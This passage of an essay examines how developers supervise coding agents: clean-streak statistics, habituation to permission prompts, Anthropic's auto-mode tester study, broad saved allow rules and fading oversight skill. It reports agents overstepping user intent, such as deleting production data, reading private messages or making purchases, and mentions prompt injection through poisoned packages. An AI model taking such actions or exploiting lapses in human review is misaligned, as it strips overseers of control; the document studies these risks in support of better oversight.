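All of these calculations treat the sessions as repeated trials of the same thing, but the agent changes, because vendors replace the underlying models several times a year. If a new model arrived after 600 of the 750 sessions, she has only 150 sessions of direct evidence about the current one, and the bound from those is 2 percent. The new model may well be safer, but she would need other evidence to conclude that. Tasks change as well, and hundreds of sessions spent fixing page layouts are little evidence that the agent will handle a database migration safely.

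Feynman describes a similar problem with the shuttle's main engines. Challenger and earlier flights mostly ran them at 104 percent of rated power, but future flights with heavier loads were to use 109 percent. Engineers judged from material data that turbine blades would crack about twice as fast at the higher level, so they counted each second at 104 percent as half a second at 109 percent. The conversion was uncertain, but it was an attempt to account for the higher power. Developers have no agreed way to convert sessions on a test database into an equivalent number on a production database.

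Access tends to widen during a streak. None of the sessions the shop developer ran before she loaded the production password had tested what the agent would do with live orders. After the first session that did, her record for that situation was one clean session. The approximation 3/n does not work for a single session, but the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95 percent. The possible loss had grown too. In March she would have lost an afternoon's work in a disaster, so even a high failure rate was tolerable. A streak from those conditions could not justify the same settings in November.

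Sessions may not be independent. If an attacker plants instructions in a popular software package, every agent that downloads it may face the same attack in the same week. A year without such an attack shows little about how an agent would respond to one. Pooling records doesn't remove this limit, because even 15,000 sessions show little about how agents respond to prompt injection if none of them included an attack.

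A clean streak can also include harmful sessions that nobody noticed. If a developer would notice a fraction s of harmful sessions, the rule of three applies to p × s, so the bound on p becomes 3/(n × s). If she would notice half of them, 750 apparently clean sessions give a bound of 0.8 percent. If she would notice only one in ten leaks, the bound for leaks is 4 percent. Some harm also surfaces late, such as a deleted column that nobody needs until the annual accounts. Turning off prompts may make harm harder to notice, since the developer sees fewer of the commands.

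People can also lengthen a run without incidents by changing what counts as a failure. The US aviation regulator treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Feynman reports that NASA's reviewers came to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A developer does much the same if she records a deleted branch as an incident at first but later treats it as ordinary cleanup.

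If the developer was reading commands at the prompts and refusing dangerous ones, her record without an incident reflects both the agent and her checking. The incident rate is p × (1 − d), where p is the share of sessions in which the agent attempts something harmful and d is the share of those attempts she catches. If she catches 90 percent, an upper bound of 0.4 percent on the incident rate means the agent could be attempting something harmful in as many as 4 percent of sessions. Her record therefore doesn't show that she can safely turn off the prompts, since they are part of the reason nothing has gone wrong. The number of dangerous commands she refused would be far more useful to know.

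### When a clean streak is real evidence

A run of clean sessions can still be enough evidence to justify skipping a check. If the true incident rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 750 clean sessions would be about 1 in 1,900, so such a record nearly rules out a rate that high under the same conditions. Even if the rate is at the upper bound of 0.4 percent and the check would catch every incident, skipping a check that costs $8.33 saves money on average when the worst likely loss is below about $2,100. For a developer who keeps using the same model on similar tasks, with a test database she can rebuild in a minute, a clean year is ample evidence that prompts are not worth her time.

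Sessions without an incident are stronger evidence of safety if the agent had real opportunities to do harm and the developer would have seen the result. A team could run the agent thousands of times on a copy of the production system and compare the database before and after each run. If 6,000 varied runs were clean, that would support an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 on the rate of harmful runs for tasks of that kind, without putting customers at risk.

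A record of failures and repairs can be more informative than a clean one. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers investigated the failures and fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. His estimate was rough, but it rested on known faults and on evidence that the repairs had helped, which a record without failures cannot provide.

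### How people learn about rare events

Few developers work out any of this. They form an impression of an agent by using it, and experiments suggest that people who learn about risks this way give rare events too little weight. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could sample each gamble's outcomes by pressing a button as often as they liked, before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

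One of the six problems resembles the choice between checking an agent and trusting it. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent gambled, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by sampling.

Part of the explanation is that the students sampled so little. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and across all problems 78 percent saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of each student's sample predicted 75 percent of the final choices, and the first half only 59 percent. Rare events are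 unlikely to have happened recently, so this reliance on recent draws would lead people to give them too little weight even in a large sample.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is psychological. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains it. On this account, people who happen not to see a rare event behave sensibly given what they saw. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) recounts this suggestion but argues that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. For the team of twenty, sampling error alone is enough to give 14 people a misleading record. If it were the only problem, showing them the pooled figures should largely solve it. If people also discount rare events they have seen, a developer who loses data in January may be careless again by June.

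The experiment differs from software development. Its rare events had probabilities between 2.5 and 20 percent, and the largest loss was 64 cents. Developers also read vendors' warnings and stories about other people's deleted databases, and people who learn about risks from descriptions tend to give rare events too much weight. It is unclear whether someone who has read a frightening story but had a year of uneventful sessions would give them too much weight or too little. My guess is too little, because the sessions are more recent and more numerous.

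### Near misses that look like successes

Some sessions that end without harm come close to disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that organizations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures. They found that people tend to see a near miss as a success, feel less at risk afterwards and make riskier choices.

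Dillon and Tinsley later tested this with hurricanes in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015). Before facing a hurricane threat, participants heard about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, one with obvious negative details, or none. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. Their general willingness to take risks had not changed, but they were more optimistic, which explained some of the difference in their decisions.

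*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that a near miss can make people more or less willing to take risks, depending on how they interpret it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes a disaster that did not happen, which suggests resilience, from one that almost happened, which suggests vulnerability. People judge the danger differently in the two cases even when the facts and the statistical risk are the same. Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996, and Dillon cites a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter that found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached afterwards.

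Suppose an agent tries to delete a table of live orders and fails because the database password expired that morning. The developer could conclude that the system withstood a mistake, or that she would have lost the orders a day earlier. NASA officials reasoned in the first way when they found that an O-ring had eroded a third of the way to the depth at which one failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack.

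Near misses also provide information that a count of harmful sessions leaves out. Suppose none of the developer's 750 sessions caused harm, but only luck prevented it in four of them, and about one in ten such events would normally end badly. She should then estimate the failure rate at around 1 in 1,900 sessions. If she counts those four sessions as successes, she has only a year without harm to base an estimate on.

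## How repeated prompts wear down attention

Most permission prompts are for harmless commands, so they give people no practice at spotting a dangerous one. Psychologists have studied how attention fades under such conditions, first with computer warnings and automated machinery. In 2026, Anthropic measured how often people working with a coding agent miss a dangerous command.

### From a harmless prompt to a reflexive click

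Suppose the shop developer has a colleague who works in Manual mode. On his first day he reads every prompt. The agent asks to run the tests, edit a file or download a package, and each time the right answer is yes. After a few dozen prompts he knows where "Yes" is, and he presses Enter while still thinking about the bug he is fixing. Then the agent asks to run a migration on the production database. The prompt has the same box and the same options, and only one line of text is different.

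Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps coming without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a warning and unconsciously compares later warnings with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the new warning.

The researchers measured the effect on 102 students, who used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store they believed was unconnected to the researchers. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students first had to pass a quiz on these rules, and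 they knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps.

The students saw about five warnings a day. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, refusals of risky apps fell from 87 percent to 55 percent. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7 percent, which is too little to notice from one warning to the next. Over 71 warnings, the average number per student, a typical student's chance of refusing falls from 89 percent to about 54 percent. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in a day, since Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions daily.

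A second group saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, some of them animated, and their refusals fell only to 76 percent. The 21-point gap between the groups is probably due to attention, because installing a risky app was equally harmless in both. Some students may also have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated, since no one lost a photo or any money. In a companion experiment, 15 people viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes settled on fewer points in the images.

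Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes experiments in which people who had become used to ordinary notifications responded less to security warnings. This may happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. For the colleague in Manual mode, dozens of prompts about running tests could weaken his response to the one about the production database.

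In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields. With more repetition beforehand, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third.

### A reliable machine and a busy supervisor

Apart from habituating to the prompt, a developer may stop checking because the agent has usually been right and other work needs attention, which researchers call automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

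In one of the best-known experiments, from 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers run a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers were supposed to notice and step in. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

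After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were catching far fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. In a second experiment, volunteers only watched the gauges, with no steering or fuel to manage, and caught failures very well with either system.

A permission prompt usually reaches someone who is doing something else, such as reading code, answering a colleague or following a second agent. The flight experiment suggests that the same person could judge commands well if that were their only task. It also suggests that a steady agent is harder to supervise than an erratic one, because it gives its user few reminders to check its work.

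### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of people answering permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the displayed text, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

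The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
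| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have helped little, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, because they would have fewer prompts to get used to. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

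Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognize. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study did not directly measure whether anyone got worse. The people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster from the start. The drop fits habituation well, but it is weaker evidence than the phone experiment, which followed the same students for three weeks.

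The 17 percent is arguably the more important figure, because it means testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue during the session therefore cannot explain most of the misses. Some testers may have already had the habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the command or may have been absorbed in the coding task.

The testers may also have thought that nothing bad could happen. A deletion in a mock environment doesn't harm the tester, and approving it may even be reasonable. A developer whose own customers' orders were at risk would presumably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

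Low stakes alone do not necessarily produce such a low catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these oversteps, although they had nothing real at stake either.

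Several differences could explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, and they had no other work to distract them. Anthropic's testers had to find a single bad command among many harmless ones while doing a coding task. Their conditions were closer to ordinary work with a coding agent than Yan's were, but the 13.6 percent is still not a general measure of how well people supervise agents.

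Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The outside vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the August announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the study, and a catch rate means little without one, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100 percent. In March, however, Anthropic had reported that auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' work, so the 89 percent catch rate probably does not come from blocking indiscriminately.

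The March tests also included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user intended, and auto mode missed 17 percent of them. Some of those cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such commands. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Evidence from real projects is consistent with the tester study. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting production data, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own modes. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look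 worse than it is.

A gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 percent is unlikely to come entirely from the mock environment or Anthropic's choice of commands. The exact figures could still be quite different for developers working on systems they know and care about.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

Before the tester study, the usual evidence of inattention was that people rarely refuse permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of these prompts and attributed this to "approval fatigue". By August the figure was 97 percent.

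A high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. If 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive person approves 99 percent. Let q be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, d the share of those that people refuse, and f the share of harmless prompts that they refuse anyway, perhaps because they have changed their mind about the task. The refusal rate is then

q × d + (1 − q) × f

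Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. People will approve about 97 percent of prompts whether they refuse every dangerous command and 2.9 percent of the harmless ones, or no dangerous commands and 3 percent of the harmless ones. The approval rate therefore doesn't show what share of dangerous commands people catch. To measure that, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count the refusals, as Anthropic did with the testers.

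The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, which could be because users paid less attention or because better models proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of people and prompts may also have changed, because many users had turned off some or all of their prompts.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its permission prompts. People who use coding agents are evidently willing to tell them no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) suggests one reason they rarely do so at a permission prompt. Plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, whereas a typical command prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Plans also appear less often, so people have less chance to get used to them.

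But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. The shop developer might turn down a plan for discount codes because she wants a simpler design, whereas nobody cares how the agent lists a folder. Plans may also be wrong more often than individual commands. A fairer comparison would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a prompt, then count how many people object to each.

### What developers say about their own attention

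Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognized the same patterns. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

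Trust in the agent also played a part, with 31.8 percent of survey respondents saying they step back after it has performed reliably several times. This is closer to complacency than to habituation, and it may be justified if the agent's record covers the kind of work it is about to do. One interviewee, however, had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a related pattern among people who review agents' finished code, whose approvals rise as they gain experience.

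Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6 percent figure is probably too low, because people may not recognize or admit their own carelessness. The answers are hard to reconcile, since about 70 percent of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48 percent said they read requests carefully, and 21 percent approve by default. The survey also relied on volunteers from professional contacts and online communities, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most developers. It is therefore better evidence that fading care is common than a measure of its exact rate.

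Among respondents, 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said they look harder at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention, and if it worked, it would hardly matter that they skim requests to list a folder or run a test.

People have to read a request to discover that it deserves a closer look. Someone who has stopped reading a familiar prompt can easily miss a deletion in it, and a harmless-looking script can contain one. This may be how most survey respondents could sincerely say that they scrutinize dangerous requests while most of Anthropic's testers approved one. However, the respondents and testers were different people, and the survey did not check what its respondents actually did.

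### How fading attention becomes a new standard

Fading attention is separate from normalization, because a person's attention can fade within an afternoon while their standard stays the same. After three weeks of installing more and more risky apps, the students in the experiment by Vance and colleagues still rated the forbidden permissions 6.03 on a seven-point scale of concern, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. They often accepted permissions they knew they should refuse. The lapse was partly reversible, since the odds of a refusal roughly doubled after a break of a day or more.

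Normalization changes the standard itself, and it can happen to people who are paying close attention, as Thiokol's engineers were when they came to accept O-ring erosion.

The colleague in Manual mode shows how the first process can contribute to the second. By summer he approves almost everything unread, although he would still say that someone ought to check each command. Then he looks back over several thousand prompts and sees that he has refused hardly any and that nothing has gone wrong. He could naturally conclude that the prompts are pointless.

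He is partly right. He was barely checking, so his record is about as much evidence about the agent as the same number of sessions in bypass mode would be. A check that catches so little is also hardly worth the effort. But it catches little largely because he stopped reading the prompts, so his own inattention has become a reason to abolish it. He has not considered whether the check would be worth keeping for production migrations if he read them.

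Anthropic also observed that people approve nearly everything, but it replaced the prompts with another check and tested that check. A developer who responds by switching to bypass mode removes the prompts without replacing them.

Some researchers have proposed permission systems that learn from a person's past decisions and apply them to future requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or hurry, so such a system should not treat them as a stable preference. If it did, approvals that a user gave while tired or rushed would determine what the agent may do later.

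The same thing happens when the colleague gets tired of the prompts and saves a broad allow rule by hand. Before that, he might have come back rested from a weekend, read the first prompt properly and noticed the name of the production database. Once the rule is in place, the migration runs without a prompt, so he no longer has that chance to catch it.

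## How a one-off shortcut becomes a permanent setting

A saved allow rule stays in force until somebody deletes it. People usually save one to get through their current task, so a rule meant for a small job can later apply to work they hadn't considered.

### From one prompt to a standing rule

In July, the colleague in Manual mode asks the agent to clean up a spreadsheet of old product descriptions. The agent writes a short Python script, runs it, looks at the output and writes another. Each run triggers a permission prompt. He picks "don't ask again" for the first script, but the next one has a different name and the prompt returns. After the sixth prompt, he opens the permissions menu and adds a rule, `Bash(python *)`, which allows any command that starts with `python`, and the spreadsheet is ready by lunch.

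Saved rules tend to become broad because, as the security company UpGuard (2026) points out, a rule has to cover commands that are similar but not identical, or the prompts will keep coming. Sometimes the program itself proposes the broad rule. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a developer describes choosing "don't ask again" when the agent first used the PowerShell command line. Claude Code then saved a rule for every PowerShell command in that project. According to Anthropic's documentation, approving a chain of commands this way can save up to five rules at once. The prompt offers the option only if it can show everything the rule would allow, so people who still read the prompts can see what they are approving.

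The timing of the choice probably matters too. Salerno and colleagues note that when Yan let people set standing rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of the rules. Nothing had interrupted these people yet when they made that choice.

The colleague saves his rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, the personal settings file where Claude Code also saves rules that users accept at a prompt. Claude Code keeps this file out of commits, so teammates who review his code will not see the rule.

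In October, some customers have paid the wrong price, and he asks the agent to correct their orders. The July rule still applies because he is in the same repository, but his terminal now has the production password. The agent writes a Python script that updates the orders and runs it without asking for his approval. The worst likely outcome in July was a garbled spreadsheet, but now the agent can change live orders, and he has never considered whether it should be able to do that without asking.

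*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, calls it "privilege drift" when a permission granted for one purpose silently comes to cover another. Here the text of the rule is the same as in July, but what a Python command in that terminal can reach has changed.

### Why a rule for Python covers nearly everything

The `python` command runs any program it is given, and that program can delete a folder, send a file to an outside server, change a database or start any other command on the machine. Claude Code compares the text of the command with the rule, so `python fix_prices.py` matches whether the script corrects three orders or deletes them all. The agent can also write a short program directly in the command, after `python -c`, so there may be no new file for the developer to approve.

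A deny rule that blocks the `rm` command does not stop a Python program from deleting files without calling `rm`. A sandbox would still limit which files the program could delete, whatever language it was written in.

Rules for `node`, which runs JavaScript, have the same problem. Some other commands are easier to contain. For example, `find` normally searches for files but can also delete them or start other programs, so Claude Code does not let a general `find` rule cover those uses. Claude Code can detect them from the text of the command, whereas the dangerous part of a Python command may be inside the script it runs.

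People may therefore break their own limits without noticing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 percent of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Outside a sandbox, a rule that allows Python commands lets the agent read any file its user can read, including files with saved passwords.

Such rules are common. In January 2026, UpGuard published a count of the permissions in 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public repositories. Of these, 14.5 percent allowed any Python command, 14.4 percent any Node command and 22.2 percent `rm` on anything. Some developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues combine blanket approvals with a few forbidden commands or files, but only 1.1 percent of UpGuard's files contained a deny rule. UpGuard is a security vendor, and its sample is unusual because these files are not normally published. People who publish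 theirs may be less careful than most.

### How many users have saved broad permissions

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 include users who do not publish their settings. Among active command-line users of Claude Code, 49.5 percent had created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent.

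Those two figures could be shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who has created a rule has created one that amounts to full access. If they are shares of the rule-makers, about 24 percent of all users have created such a rule, which is still a lot. UpGuard's count fits the lower figure better, since at most 31.5 percent of the files in its sample had any of the Python, Node and shell rules.

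The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some growth is expected when rules do not expire, because someone who saved a rule in March still counts in June, even if they would not save it again.

Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes both developers who clicked it once, for `npm test`, and developers who never see a prompt. It is more worrying that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, because the user had given up every check before the agent proposed its first action. Some of these sessions presumably ran in containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but it does not say how many.

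### What changes as people gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other software that uses Anthropic's models. It tracked how often people let the agent run with no manual approval ("full auto-approve") and how often they interrupted it. In this study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

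| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
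| Interventions per session inside Anthropic | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Auto-approval rose gradually, which Anthropic interprets as users' trust growing steadily. Anthropic adds that some of the rise may also have come from people who had always wanted auto-approval but took a while to turn it on, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

The table shows the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded; the median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. That length grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users were also trusting the agent more and giving it harder tasks. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users had doubled since the start of the year and people were returning from holiday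 projects to more tightly defined work.

Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while people intervened less. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Both changes are what one would hope to see if the trust was justified, but a Claude model judged which tasks succeeded, and a task can succeed even if the agent damages something else.

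Anthropic's main interpretation of the first two rows of the table is that people have replaced approval with monitoring. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, monitoring may be better supervision than clicking through prompts, so Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

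The study has several acknowledged limits. It covers one company's models over a few months, and Claude classified the sessions because privacy rules kept researchers from reading them. Interruptions could have risen because the tasks got harder and needed more human input. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, since developers can test and compare results before release.

### Whether monitoring replaces approval

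Surveys give this interpretation some support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57 percent of the 203 developers surveyed said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3 percent said they check the result afterwards.

However, interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely. In Manual mode, a developer can refuse a command at the prompt. Without prompts, the developer can stop it only by interrupting, so some of the increase from 5 to 9 percent may be interruptions that replaced refusals. The published averages also do not show that the same people both auto-approve more and interrupt more. Sessions with full auto-approve might have few interruptions, while other experienced users, still in Manual mode,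 account for most of the increase. Comparing interruption rates within each mode would test this.

People say they interrupt agents more often because of the quality of the work than because of danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of developers intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it is about to run a risky command. Only 20 percent said they log or audit what agents do.

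An interruption can also come too late. A developer might notice within ten seconds that the agent has connected to the wrong database, but a command that empties a table may finish in under a second. In practice, developers mostly correct the agent after it has done the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to log. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns but objected to its output in 45.7 percent.

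Late correction is good enough for most mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, using a language model to identify 16,118 occasions on which a developer had to correct the agent or push back. In 90.5 percent of these, the mistake wasted effort and reduced trust without causing irreversible damage. But the analysis includes only problems that developers noticed and mentioned in the chat, so it would miss a silent leak. Damage in command-line sessions was also more likely to extend to the project or to outside systems.

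Interviews suggest that developers may monitor agents less than the surveys imply. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who rarely followed an agent's work in real time and mostly reviewed the result. When they did look at its logs or reasoning, they skimmed. The researchers suspect that this was because the agents' tasks were small and finished quickly. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company, so habits elsewhere may differ. Still, it is easier to claim to intervene "when needed" in a survey than in an hour-long interview, where developers have to describe doing it.

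The experienced users in Anthropic's study may also be different people from the beginners, because those who disliked the tool had left before reaching that level of experience. The curves include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so reaching 750 sessions before the study appeared five months later required an average of about five a day.

An example shows how this could produce the same curve. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything from the start, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes their habits. If 12 of the first group and 18 of the second are still there after 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve has doubled to 40 percent. But this requires people who auto-approve to be almost three times as likely to stay as those who don't. That is a large difference, so some users probably did change their habits, though the real change could be considerably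 smaller than the curve suggests. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how many changed.

The evidence supports part of Anthropic's interpretation, because experienced users do keep correcting their agents. But they mostly seem to correct the work after seeing it, which does not replace a check before an irreversible action.

### Why people seldom go back

None of these sources reports how often people delete a rule or give up bypass mode, so the evidence that they seldom do is indirect. Part of that evidence is that rules are easier to save than to remove. Saving a rule takes one click, at the moment when it is most welcome. To remove it, the user has to remember that it exists, open the permissions menu, find it in the list and accept that the prompts will return. UpGuard recommends periodic reviews because a broad Python rule, once added, "stays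 there". In an ordinary session, the only sign that the colleague's July rule is still in use would be the absence of a prompt.

Forgotten approvals have already caused leaks. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports that, of about 46,500 packages monitored on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, 428 contained Claude Code's personal settings file. Of those files, 33 contained credentials. One included a username, password and email address in a saved approval. The developers had presumably approved a command with a password in it, then forgotten about it.

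Research on permission systems has paid little attention to removing permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke a permission they had granted, though most of the commercial agents it examined do. Across 435 works, *Always-On Agents* found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire. Users of products like Claude Code can therefore remove a rule, but they have to remember to do it.

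Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let commands skip the second model's review. But Anthropic explains that the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes to another mode. Suppose the colleague has moved to auto mode by December and switches back to Manual for a production migration because he wants to see every step. His July rule takes effect again, and a Python script that performs the migration runs without his approval or a second model's review.

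A developer can delete a rule in a few seconds, but the ability to judge an agent's work may take longer to recover. The central claim of the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. People who supervise agents work through fewer problems themselves and gradually lose the skill and the knowledge of the current situation that they would need to step in.

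Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use approvals and completed tasks as signs of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor confident, simplified summaries, which are harder to check. The researchers present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

Some developers notice that they are losing knowledge of their code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble changing a font size because the agent had written the code. Of the 21 people surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), nearly all of whom had at least eight years of programming experience, 12 worried about losing their understanding of the codebase and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

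The evidence that supervisory skill itself declines is weaker. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, concerns other uses of AI. None of the research they cite compares how well the same developers catch dangerous commands before and after a year of auto-approve. Anthropic suggests instead that experienced users interrupt more because they can better tell when an agent needs help. Both could be true, since a developer can get better at noticing that an agent is stuck while forgetting how the order database works.

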